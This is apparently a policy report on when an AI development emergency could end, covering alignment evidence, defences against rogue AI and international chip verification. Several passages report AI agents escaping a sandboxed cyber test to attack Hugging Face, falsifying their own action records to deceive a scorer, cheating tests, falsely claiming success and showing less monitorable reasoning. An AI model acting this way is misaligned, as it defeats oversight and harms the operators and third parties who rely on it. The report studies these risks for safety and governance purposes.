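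Monitoring already catches real incidents. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Either delay would be too long with a model that could do serious harm in that time.

This evidence is reliable only to the extent that a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its actions, and future models' reasoning may reflect this less closely. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had become harder to monitor. Such a decline would also weaken other evidence, such as evidence about whether models recognize tests. Researchers often learn that a model suspects a test from its reasoning, so a model that stopped mentioning its suspicions could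 appear less aware of tests than before.

In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It therefore relies heavily on confinement during training, and it thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. So a leading developer does not yet make even the system claim without support from other safeguards.

### Why more evidence may not help

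A certifier would combine all these kinds of evidence, hoping that each covers the gaps in the others. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that the overall judgment could be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound, because the studies share assumptions, methods and sometimes authors.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. An assessor starts at even odds that a model is scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Ten studies test for this. An honest model passes every study, and a scheming model passes each one half the time. If the studies are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

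Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rest on the same false assumption, and that in this case a scheming model would pass every one. After the same ten passes, the probability of scheming is about 9%. A thousand more studies that shared the assumption would leave it at about 9%. Reducing it requires testing the assumption or finding evidence that doesn't depend on it, and the assessor may not know the assumption exists.

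Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues cite the "luminiferous aether", a supposed medium for light that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted until experiments and Einstein's theory led the field to abandon it. Physics recovered because people could survive its errors and test its hypotheses. Alignment researchers can reliably test their solutions only on models weaker than people, because people can still recognise when those models misbehave.

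Under the halt treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, nobody could train a model above the legal ceiling, so even a years-long record would cover only models considered safe enough to permit. Any conclusion about ASI would still be an extrapolation from those models. A joint project that kept building stronger systems could gather more relevant evidence, but it would risk building the misaligned system that the evidence is meant to rule out. One compromise would be to raise the ceiling in small steps and have researchers publish, before each step, how they expect the new models to fail. The increases would stop if the models kept failing in ways nobody had predicted.

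### Decades, or a few years with AI's help

How soon anyone could assemble such a record depends partly on whether AI can do the research. The companies' usual plan, as Bowkis and colleagues outline it, starts with alignment experiments run by AI agents that people have confirmed are not scheming. Those agents help build the safety case for a more capable generation, which then helps build the case for the next. People hand the agents primary responsibility for the research once the agents outperform them at it.

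The most direct evidence in favour comes from a study with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults to repair, including deception, social bias and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

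(trained score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. That mean is zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement, so they couldn't score well by fixing one symptom and neglecting another.

For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the safety researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' winning score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy ones.

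A smaller experiment came closer to the companies' plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet's winning solution used only about 2,400 examples.

These results make it plausible that AI will greatly speed up the repair of faults that people have already identified and can measure. They don't establish that AI can find faults nobody has thought of, because an agent needs a benchmark to improve on, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also expect harder faults to appear only during days of work, which would slow each round of testing and could let capabilities advance faster than the repairs. The agents sometimes cheated, and monitors flagged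 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, mostly for resubmitting unchanged work in the hope of a luckier score. None became a reported result, but these agents weren't trying hard to escape detection.

Scher and colleagues, who expect that a halt might need to last decades, call relying on automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble. Early AGIs may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and AGIs capable enough to do so would be more dangerous to build. The plan also works only if the early systems are aligned or people can extract honest work from systems that aren't. Scher and colleagues think each is unlikely on its face, and that people would struggle to be justifiably confident of either.

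Bowkis and colleagues worry even about agents that aren't trying to sabotage anything. Much alignment research consists of judgments that people make badly, such as how far an experiment on a weak model applies to a strong one. If developers train agents to win human approval for such judgments, the errors that remain will be the ones people are least likely to notice. Current models already give some cause for concern. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

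The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how much of the unsolved problem can be measured by a score that an agent can improve. Nobody has shown that most of it can, and the strongest results so far come from the part where success is easiest to measure. But a fixed requirement of twenty or thirty years would be just as hard to defend, because the value of a track record depends on its predictions rather than its age. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast the faults of each new generation from what researchers knew about earlier ones. A few years of successful forecasts, across several real jumps in capability, would be better evidence for a field claim than decades of work on models that barely changed.

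### Systems that other people build

Even if the researchers published an alignment method that works on ASI, other developers would still have to use it. If the method made a model less persistent, as OpenAI's choice over GPT-6.1 Astra suggests it might, a developer in a race would have a reason to use a weaker version or none. Others might use the method faithfully but for terrible purposes, since the system would do whatever its operator intended.

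The usual reply is that aligned systems would help protect everyone else. They could repair software before attackers found its flaws, watch for rogue AI and help inspectors find hidden projects. This protection might not require a field claim. An emergency body could use a few verified systems for a limited set of protective tasks, each with its own safety case, while the wider science of alignment remained unfinished.

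Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may favour the attacker however good the defender's AI is. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have capable systems before defenders finish their repairs. If the reply is nonetheless right, a certifier would need to examine the defences themselves, because even a perfectly aligned system would leave the world as exposed as before until someone used it for protection.

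## Could defences against rogue AI mark the end?

Defensive stability is a state in which defenders can detect, contain and survive attacks by rogue or misused AI, and can keep doing so as AI improves. As an end condition it has an advantage over verified alignment, because it doesn't require every developer to be careful. A town with a good fire brigade can live with a few careless cooks. But a treaty would need to put numbers on "stable", and inspectors could try to measure at least five things:

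- the time between a rogue system's first forbidden act and the moment somebody notices
- the time from then until every copy has stopped running
- the time defenders need to fix a newly found weakness, compared with the time attackers need to exploit it
- how often defenders win supervised exercises against a team that attacks them with the best available AI
- how quickly health services could detect and stop an engineered pathogen

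Averages would be misleading for most of these. If 95% of hospitals install a software fix within a week, an attacker can still target the other 5%.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Detection and containment were tested by accident in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, and had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure their full abilities. It ran the models as agents, which take many steps without a person directing each one, in sealed environments without open access to the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, was responsible for most of the attack.

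Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that errors in the test had made impossible, and they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer.

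OpenAI's own timeline starts much earlier than the attack:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet through a flaw in an internal software store. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the cyber tests and the message board, but advise that nobody needs to stop the run |
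| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over the store. They take it offline, and cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board and get online again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own infrastructure |
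| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same model family |

OpenAI received the alert that led it to the attack 11 days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, and 54 days after 26 May. The discovery was partly luck, because the activity that set off the alert had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Containment began within about a day, but OpenAI took nine more days to find and shut down the last known version. The agents had taken under 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several clusters of machines.

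A certifier should measure detection time up to the point when someone with the authority to act understands the danger. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked and the responders correctly identified the source, yet the tests continued. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July. If detection time had been measured only to the first alert, the certifier would have recorded a success.

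Hugging Face did better. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and that its own AI agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. However, its defences may not be the only reason the attack ended. Many of the attacking agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why.

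This was also a fairly easy test. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and neither account suggests that they were trying to escape for good. Some did tamper with the records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications meant to deceive the scorer. A system that set out to hide from its developer for months could be much harder to catch. On the other hand, OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. It also responded faster when a model reached a public chatbot in September, which suggests some improvement, though that case was simpler.

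The July attack rates very differently on two published scales of seriousness. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. The features of level 4 include three or more warning signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, all of which the attack arguably had. They also include widespread incidents in ordinary use, which it did not have. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades events by severity and by how hard they are to stop. The attack would probably fall into its lowest category, "deviation", because the damage was far below that of a national emergency. A treaty that required "no serious incidents" would therefore have to specify whether alarming behaviour counts when it causes little harm.

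### The adaptation period

When a dangerous capability first appears, only one or two companies usually have it. They can restrict access and let defenders use it first, to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have it too. The adaptation period, which the policy researcher Helen Toner has called an "adaptation buffer", is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available.

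The lag of open-weight models gives a rough estimate of its length. Anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and the developer can never recall it. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks and nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks.

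Suppose defenders need nine months to harden the world's important systems against a new generation of AI, and the lag is four months. For the remaining five months, attackers have a capability that the defences can't yet withstand. In general,

exposure per generation = hardening time − lag

and exposure is zero if hardening takes less time than diffusion. If a new generation arrives every six months, the world is exposed for five months out of every six. If one arrives every five months or sooner, the exposure never stops.

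Defensive stability therefore requires hardening to outpace diffusion over several generations. A single success might only mean that one capability was easy to defend against, or that open developers had a slow year. The lag can also shrink even if the defences stay the same. A society that took six months to harden its systems would have had no exposure at the lags AISI measured in 2025, but could be exposed for up to two months at the lags it measured in 2026.

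The estimates of the lag are uncertain enough to change the verdict. With a seven-month lag, the exposure in the example falls from five months to two. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If the true lag is eight months rather than the estimated four, the exposure is one month. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a newer estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months on cyber tasks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

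The gap also looks wider on harder work. AISI and CAISI jointly tested a newer open model, Kimi K3, on 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged about 76%, and Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels. A certifier would want to know the lag on the most dangerous tasks, which could differ considerably from the lag on an average benchmark. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with any of the test tasks.

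Hardening takes so long because developers have to write, test and distribute a fix for each flaw, and millions of people then have to install it. During that time, attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model did this for six releases, and each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. For those releases, the time to exploit was shorter than the time to fix. Keeping fixes confidential until the update ships might help, though it would be awkward for projects that develop their code in public.

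A lag also protects only against people who have to wait for a capability to spread. It doesn't protect against a rogue system at the frontier, or against someone who steals a frontier system. In July, the attackers were running on a model that OpenAI had never released. Hugging Face's investigators, who were using GLM-5.2, had no adaptation period.

### What simulated attacks measure

AISI has built simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test how far models can carry an attack without human help. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's May 2026 results, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3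 of 10 attempts. On separate tests of individual skills, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

An attacker can afford a great many attempts. AISI estimates that a long attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open. The cheaper models got less far, with GLM-5.2 stalling after about the eleventh step of "The Last Ones".

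These results are good evidence that offence has improved quickly, but much weaker evidence that an attack on a real company would succeed. The test networks are small, contain known weaknesses and have no defenders, and the model starts with a foothold inside and isn't penalised for setting off alarms. For an end condition, the same exercises would need defenders with their own AI, ordinary staffing and no warning of the date. The useful results would be how often the defenders stopped the attack and how far it had got by then.

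The exercises would also have to include the people who make decisions, because shutting out an intruder in ten minutes is of limited use if ministers then spend a week arguing about whether it was an AI. Before Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote their report, their institute ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talked through an imagined loss of control over an AI system. These exercises revealed a large gap in knowledge about the consequences.

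Even a well-run exercise would soon be out of date. AISI cites results implying that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would more than quadruple during the nine months of hardening in the earlier example. So these exercises should test defenders against the next generation of AI attackers as well as the current one, which is possible only if someone has already built that next generation.

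### Pathogens

Biology may be the hardest part of the condition to meet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. This is a warning about offence, but it doesn't measure the ability to make a weapon, which also requires materials and practical skill. It also doesn't measure how ready the defenders are.

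Readiness would depend on how soon monitoring could spot an unfamiliar pathogen, how soon manufacturers could supply a vaccine or treatment, and how well people could protect themselves in the meantime. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The Group of Seven countries have since backed a goal of having vaccines ready for first use within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. If infections doubled every five days and nothing slowed them, they would double 20 times in 100 days, an increase of about a millionfold.

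Protection that works before anyone has identified the pathogen is especially valuable. Stockpiled respirators, cleaner indoor air and routine genetic sequencing of wastewater would help against a new disease whether or not AI helped design it. An inspector could at least count the respirators and test the air filters without waiting for a catastrophe.

### Does defence eventually win?

Some people who are not calling for an emergency mandate also argue for building defences first. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that people should deliberately speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as secure software, better air filtration and tools for checking information. He called this approach "d/acc", for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. It appealed to him partly because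 he thought a well-defended world would rely less on a central authority for protection, and he distrusted plans to put advanced AI under one organisation.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that restricting a capability gets harder as more developers acquire it, so societies also need to reduce the harm it causes once people have it. They can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For a cyberattack on a power grid, that might mean penalties for attackers, more secure software and backup generators, respectively.

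MIRI's two concerns about defence are that some technologies favour attackers and that repairs may come too late. More time would solve only the second problem.

Software illustrates the second problem. In a 2019 paper, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe suggested that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. A simple model shows how. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and the defender finds and fixes each one with probability *d*. If their searches are independent, the attacker can expect to have

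*N* × *a* × (1 − *d*)

flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws and equally good searchers on each side, that comes to 9 when both find 10% of them, 25 when both find half, 9 again at 90%, and about 1 at 99%. Better AI makes the situation worse until both sides find half the flaws, and then it helps the defender. Real programmers keep adding flaws, and fixes take time, so the later advantage isn't guaranteed. Still, the model offers a reason to expect an acute period in cybersecurity that could actually end.

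The July attack can support either side of the dispute. The software developer Simon Willison concluded that the best models without guardrails will find an exploit if one exists. If so, defenders with the same models can find it too, preferably before they release the software. But Willison (2026) also quotes Hugging Face's lesson that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

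Biology looks more like MIRI's first problem. Doctors can't find and fix every flaw in the human body in advance. An attacker needs only one pathogen that spreads, while defenders have to protect billions of people against many possible ones. Physical defences such as air filtration might reduce the attacker's advantage, since they don't depend on the pathogen's design, but nobody has tried to protect a whole society that way.

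### The strategy-stealing assumption

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave this dispute a more general form in a 2019 essay, *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player in the board game Hex can't have a guaranteed way to win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, because an extra piece on the board is never a disadvantage.

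Christiano applied a similar idea to competition with AI. Suppose people and the AI systems that serve them control 99% of the world's resources, and misaligned systems control 1%. He assumes that whatever the misaligned systems do to gain influence, the other side can do on a scale 99 times larger, so it should have about 99% of the influence in the long run. If this assumption holds, the acute period could end while rogue systems still control a small share of resources.

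This works only if copying is possible, and Christiano himself discussed ways it might not be. If alignment is hard, the AI that people can trust may be less capable than the AI they can't. People also need food, air and a working society, whereas a misaligned system might need only computers and power. A plague designed by the 1% could kill most of humanity, and the 99% would gain nothing by releasing their own. The resources that give the 99% economic influence may not protect them from an attack that requires very few resources.

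Hugging Face faced a small version of this problem when its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", so the staff had to use a weaker open model. Companies could fix this by verifying defenders in advance, but no such arrangement would make people less vulnerable to disease. An end condition based on strategy-stealing would therefore be far more credible for cyberattacks than for pathogens.

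### Would stability survive the end of a monopoly?

An emergency body would make defences look better than they are. Suppose it keeps each new capability to itself for two years, and defenders take nine months to prepare. Exposure is zero each time, so the record seems to satisfy the condition. If the body then gives up its monopoly and the lag before others get a new capability returns to four months, the same defences leave five months of exposure for each one.

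Certifiers would therefore have to compare how long hardening took under the monopoly with the lag they expected after it ended. That lag could be even shorter than today's if the body published its methods or rival companies rushed to catch up. Certifiers would also need to know whether defenders had relied on privileges that would end with the mandate, such as early access to the body's strongest systems or AI guards that only the body could operate.

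The body could test the defences while its monopoly was still in force. It would give its newest system to the defenders, then four months later to a supervised team of attackers, and see whether the defences held. It would repeat this over several generations of the system, with no special help for the defenders. A joint project like Forethought's could run such trials, but a halt would provide no new generations to test.

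The defences would also need upkeep after the handover. Stix and colleagues argue that a society may enter a lasting "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough capability and access to cause a catastrophe if something goes wrong. They think this vulnerability would remain even if alignment were solved, because ordinary malfunctions could still occur. They propose holding the danger in "perennial suspension" through monitoring, limits on what AI systems may do and emergency plans. If they are right, a government could end a monopoly on development once defences were reliably faster than diffusion, but it could not then cut funding for those defences.

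A lag, however long, would also not protect the world from a state that secretly built a frontier system and used it before anyone else knew the capability existed. Preventing that depends on finding the project, and defences against an attack would be only a fallback.

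## Could a global verification regime mark the end?

If inspectors could reliably find secret AI projects anywhere in the world, the emergency body might no longer need to be the only one allowed to build advanced AI. They would have to find each project early enough for governments to stop it:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Breakout time is the time a violator needs to get from the first forbidden step to a dangerous system. Detection time starts at the same step and, as with the Hugging Face attack, ends only when someone with the authority to act understands the danger. Response time runs from that point until the project stops.

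Suppose a government puts 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in an undeclared data centre and starts a training run that needs 10²⁷ FLOP. (Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take.) At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, the run would last 117 days. Satellite analysts notice the unexplained power use after 30 days. Under the draft agreement, the government then has five days to explain itself, and it must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the Executive Council orders an inspection. If the inspectors need ten days, and other governments need 14 more to agree on a shutdown and carry it out, the response takes 30 days. The shutdown would then come on day 60, 57 days before the run was due to finish.

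That margin could easily disappear. Under the draft, governments are expected to try measures such as sanctions before they use force, except in emergencies. Ninety days of sanctions would bring the total to 150 days, a month after the run would have ended.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has a similar goal of "timely detection" if a state diverts enough material for a bomb, which it puts at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its long-standing targets are to detect the diversion within one month if such material is ready for use, three months if it is still in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to make bomb parts. But the agency estimates that making them from plutonium metal would take only seven to ten days, so inspectors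 could meet the one-month target and still be too late. The world can live with that gap because a single bomb wouldn't end civilisation, but Scher and colleagues think an ASI breakout can't be allowed to happen even once.

### Locating the chips

The draft gives governments 120 days to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under monitoring at a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Because bigger clusters are both more dangerous and easier to find, Scher and colleagues would start with those:

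| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Inspectors would register clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer at about the time each could finish a run at the legal ceiling, if the run had started on the agreement's first day. The largest clusters could finish such a run within hours, so inspectors would need to be on site when the agreement took effect. The detailed plan allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, although the draft's deadline is 120 days.

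Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100s. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would use 70 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines would be visible from space. Inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody had converted one into a data centre. They might not be able to find clusters of 1,000, and clusters below 100 could be quite difficult to find. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so even the Chinese government may not know where all of the country's chips are.

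New chips should be easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes one kind of machine needed to produce them. But China is building its own supply chain, which its rivals would also want to inspect.

### Checking what the chips do

The draft would let owners keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training a new one. Slow cables could help, since training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. For new training runs between 10²² FLOP and the ceiling of 10²⁴, developers would have to submit their code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on-site, would each have to approve the run in writing. Further training of models that predate the agreement would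 have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, because anyone can already download many of them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, divides verification into two tasks: confirming that declared computing is what its owner claims, and confirming that no computing has gone undeclared. At known data centres, secure chips and power meters could do both. Inspectors would rerun some of the declared work on chips they trusted and check that the results matched. They would then compare all the declared work with the amount of computing that the power readings implied, and any large gap would suggest hidden work. Baker and colleagues recommend several overlapping layers of such checks, so that the system doesn't depend on one device. Scher and colleagues draw on this study, and on another 2025 study by Ben Harack and colleagues, to argue that inspectors could track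 chips and monitor their use.

Some of these methods are ready. Governments already have satellites, sales records and power data, and the IAEA monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals. Rerunning declared work is still a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that several other mechanisms don't yet exist at the standard a treaty would need, including on-chip meters and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip controls to take two to five years to develop, and perhaps another year or two to fit to existing chips. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or owners would have to switch their chips off.

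It is also much harder to verify that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work, such as AI research, than to verify that nobody is training a new one. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models didn't seem capable enough for this to matter much. That judgment may already be out of date, because in later experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude agents beat experienced researchers' ideas for repairing known alignment faults.

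### Researchers, whistleblowers and challenge inspections

Inspectors would have to watch people as well as chips to enforce the draft's limits on research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), from MIRI's technical governance team, notes that governments may also want to ban research that would undermine verification, such as methods for training one model across many scattered sites. The paper does not settle exactly which research should be forbidden, and inspectors would need to know that before they could accuse anyone of a violation. A few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers could escape notice.

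Whistleblowers might reveal activity that satellites don't detect. The draft offers them confidential channels, protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families. It doesn't offer them money, which governments might see as a payment to defect.

A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site at another country's request. The draft allows up to 20 a year in each country, but the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its own council votes to stop it.

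Scher and colleagues rely partly on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to fill such gaps. A veto would make the other side suspicious, but a cheating government could claim it was protecting military secrets, and its rivals would lose time debating whether to believe it.

### How the margin shrinks

Scher and colleagues cite algorithmic progress of threefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now will achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Epoch AI has since put the rate nearer sixfold, which would raise today's figure to about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

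Both rates are rough estimates. Anson Ho and colleagues, whose 2024 study is the source of the threefold figure, estimated that the required computation halves every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about five to 14 months. Over three years, that range implies an improvement of about 6 to 147 times. The sixfold annual rate implies 216 times, which is above that range. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving.

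The regime's technical body could lower the limits to compensate, but it could not do so for long. After three years of threefold annual progress, a ceiling as strict as today's would be about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach that in 27 days, compared with two years for today's ceiling. To restore the two-year margin, the technical body would have to cut the largest unmonitored cluster it allows from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one. At the sixfold rate, the limit would be 0.07 of an H100, and inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do that, and think it would be wrong to try. The chip limits would therefore work for long only if the research ban also worked, and the research ban is much harder to verify.

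More chips would also shorten breakout time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows this with a model of two rival countries that both pause when the leader is six months ahead. If the follower cheats at once, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. But both countries double their computing power every six months during the pause, so if the follower waits two years before cheating, it needs only 5.74 months.

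As that window narrows, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter each other. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months, when the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries would have no reason to enter it. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, and they depend on assumptions about what each country would gain or lose. Even so, they give reason to worry that the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, might not last.

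Under the draft, the Executive Council could cap chip production, which would be a partial remedy. Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them would be a harsher one. Scher and colleagues think a violator might then need a decade or more to break out, so even slow inspectors would be good enough. They decided against this because the world would lose the use of AI systems that are safe to run.

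### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China, which would have to lead such a regime, have so far agreed to little more than talking. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing promised it "in November 2026". The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but President Trump uses that term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the two sides are discussing ASI.

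On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). News reports of the summit describe no separate session of the dialogue, so the leaders' meeting may have been the promised exchange. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the meeting that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Trump also told the other leaders that the United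 States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

None of these announcements mentions counting chips, inspecting data centres or limiting training. Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path in which a joint declaration on uses of AI belongs to the first stage, secure communication channels to the second, and a full agreement to the fourth. The incident channel could speed up the response to an accident or a rogue system, but a cheating government would be unlikely to use it to report its own violations.

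### What could end, and what would have to stay

A working verification regime would remove one of the main reasons for a development monopoly, which is that nobody can police other developers. The emergency body could license others to build advanced AI under inspection, much as states run their own nuclear reactors under IAEA inspection. But the regime's success would not be grounds for ending the inspections. If they stopped because inspectors had found no secret projects, a later breakout would take longer to detect but could happen just as quickly.

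Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes a "relaxation condition", which loosens an agreement's limits, from a "termination condition", which ends the agreement. Reliable verification could be part of a relaxation condition but makes little sense as a termination condition. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment and found none with specific criteria for voiding the entire treaty, so there is plenty of precedent for an agreement without a termination condition.

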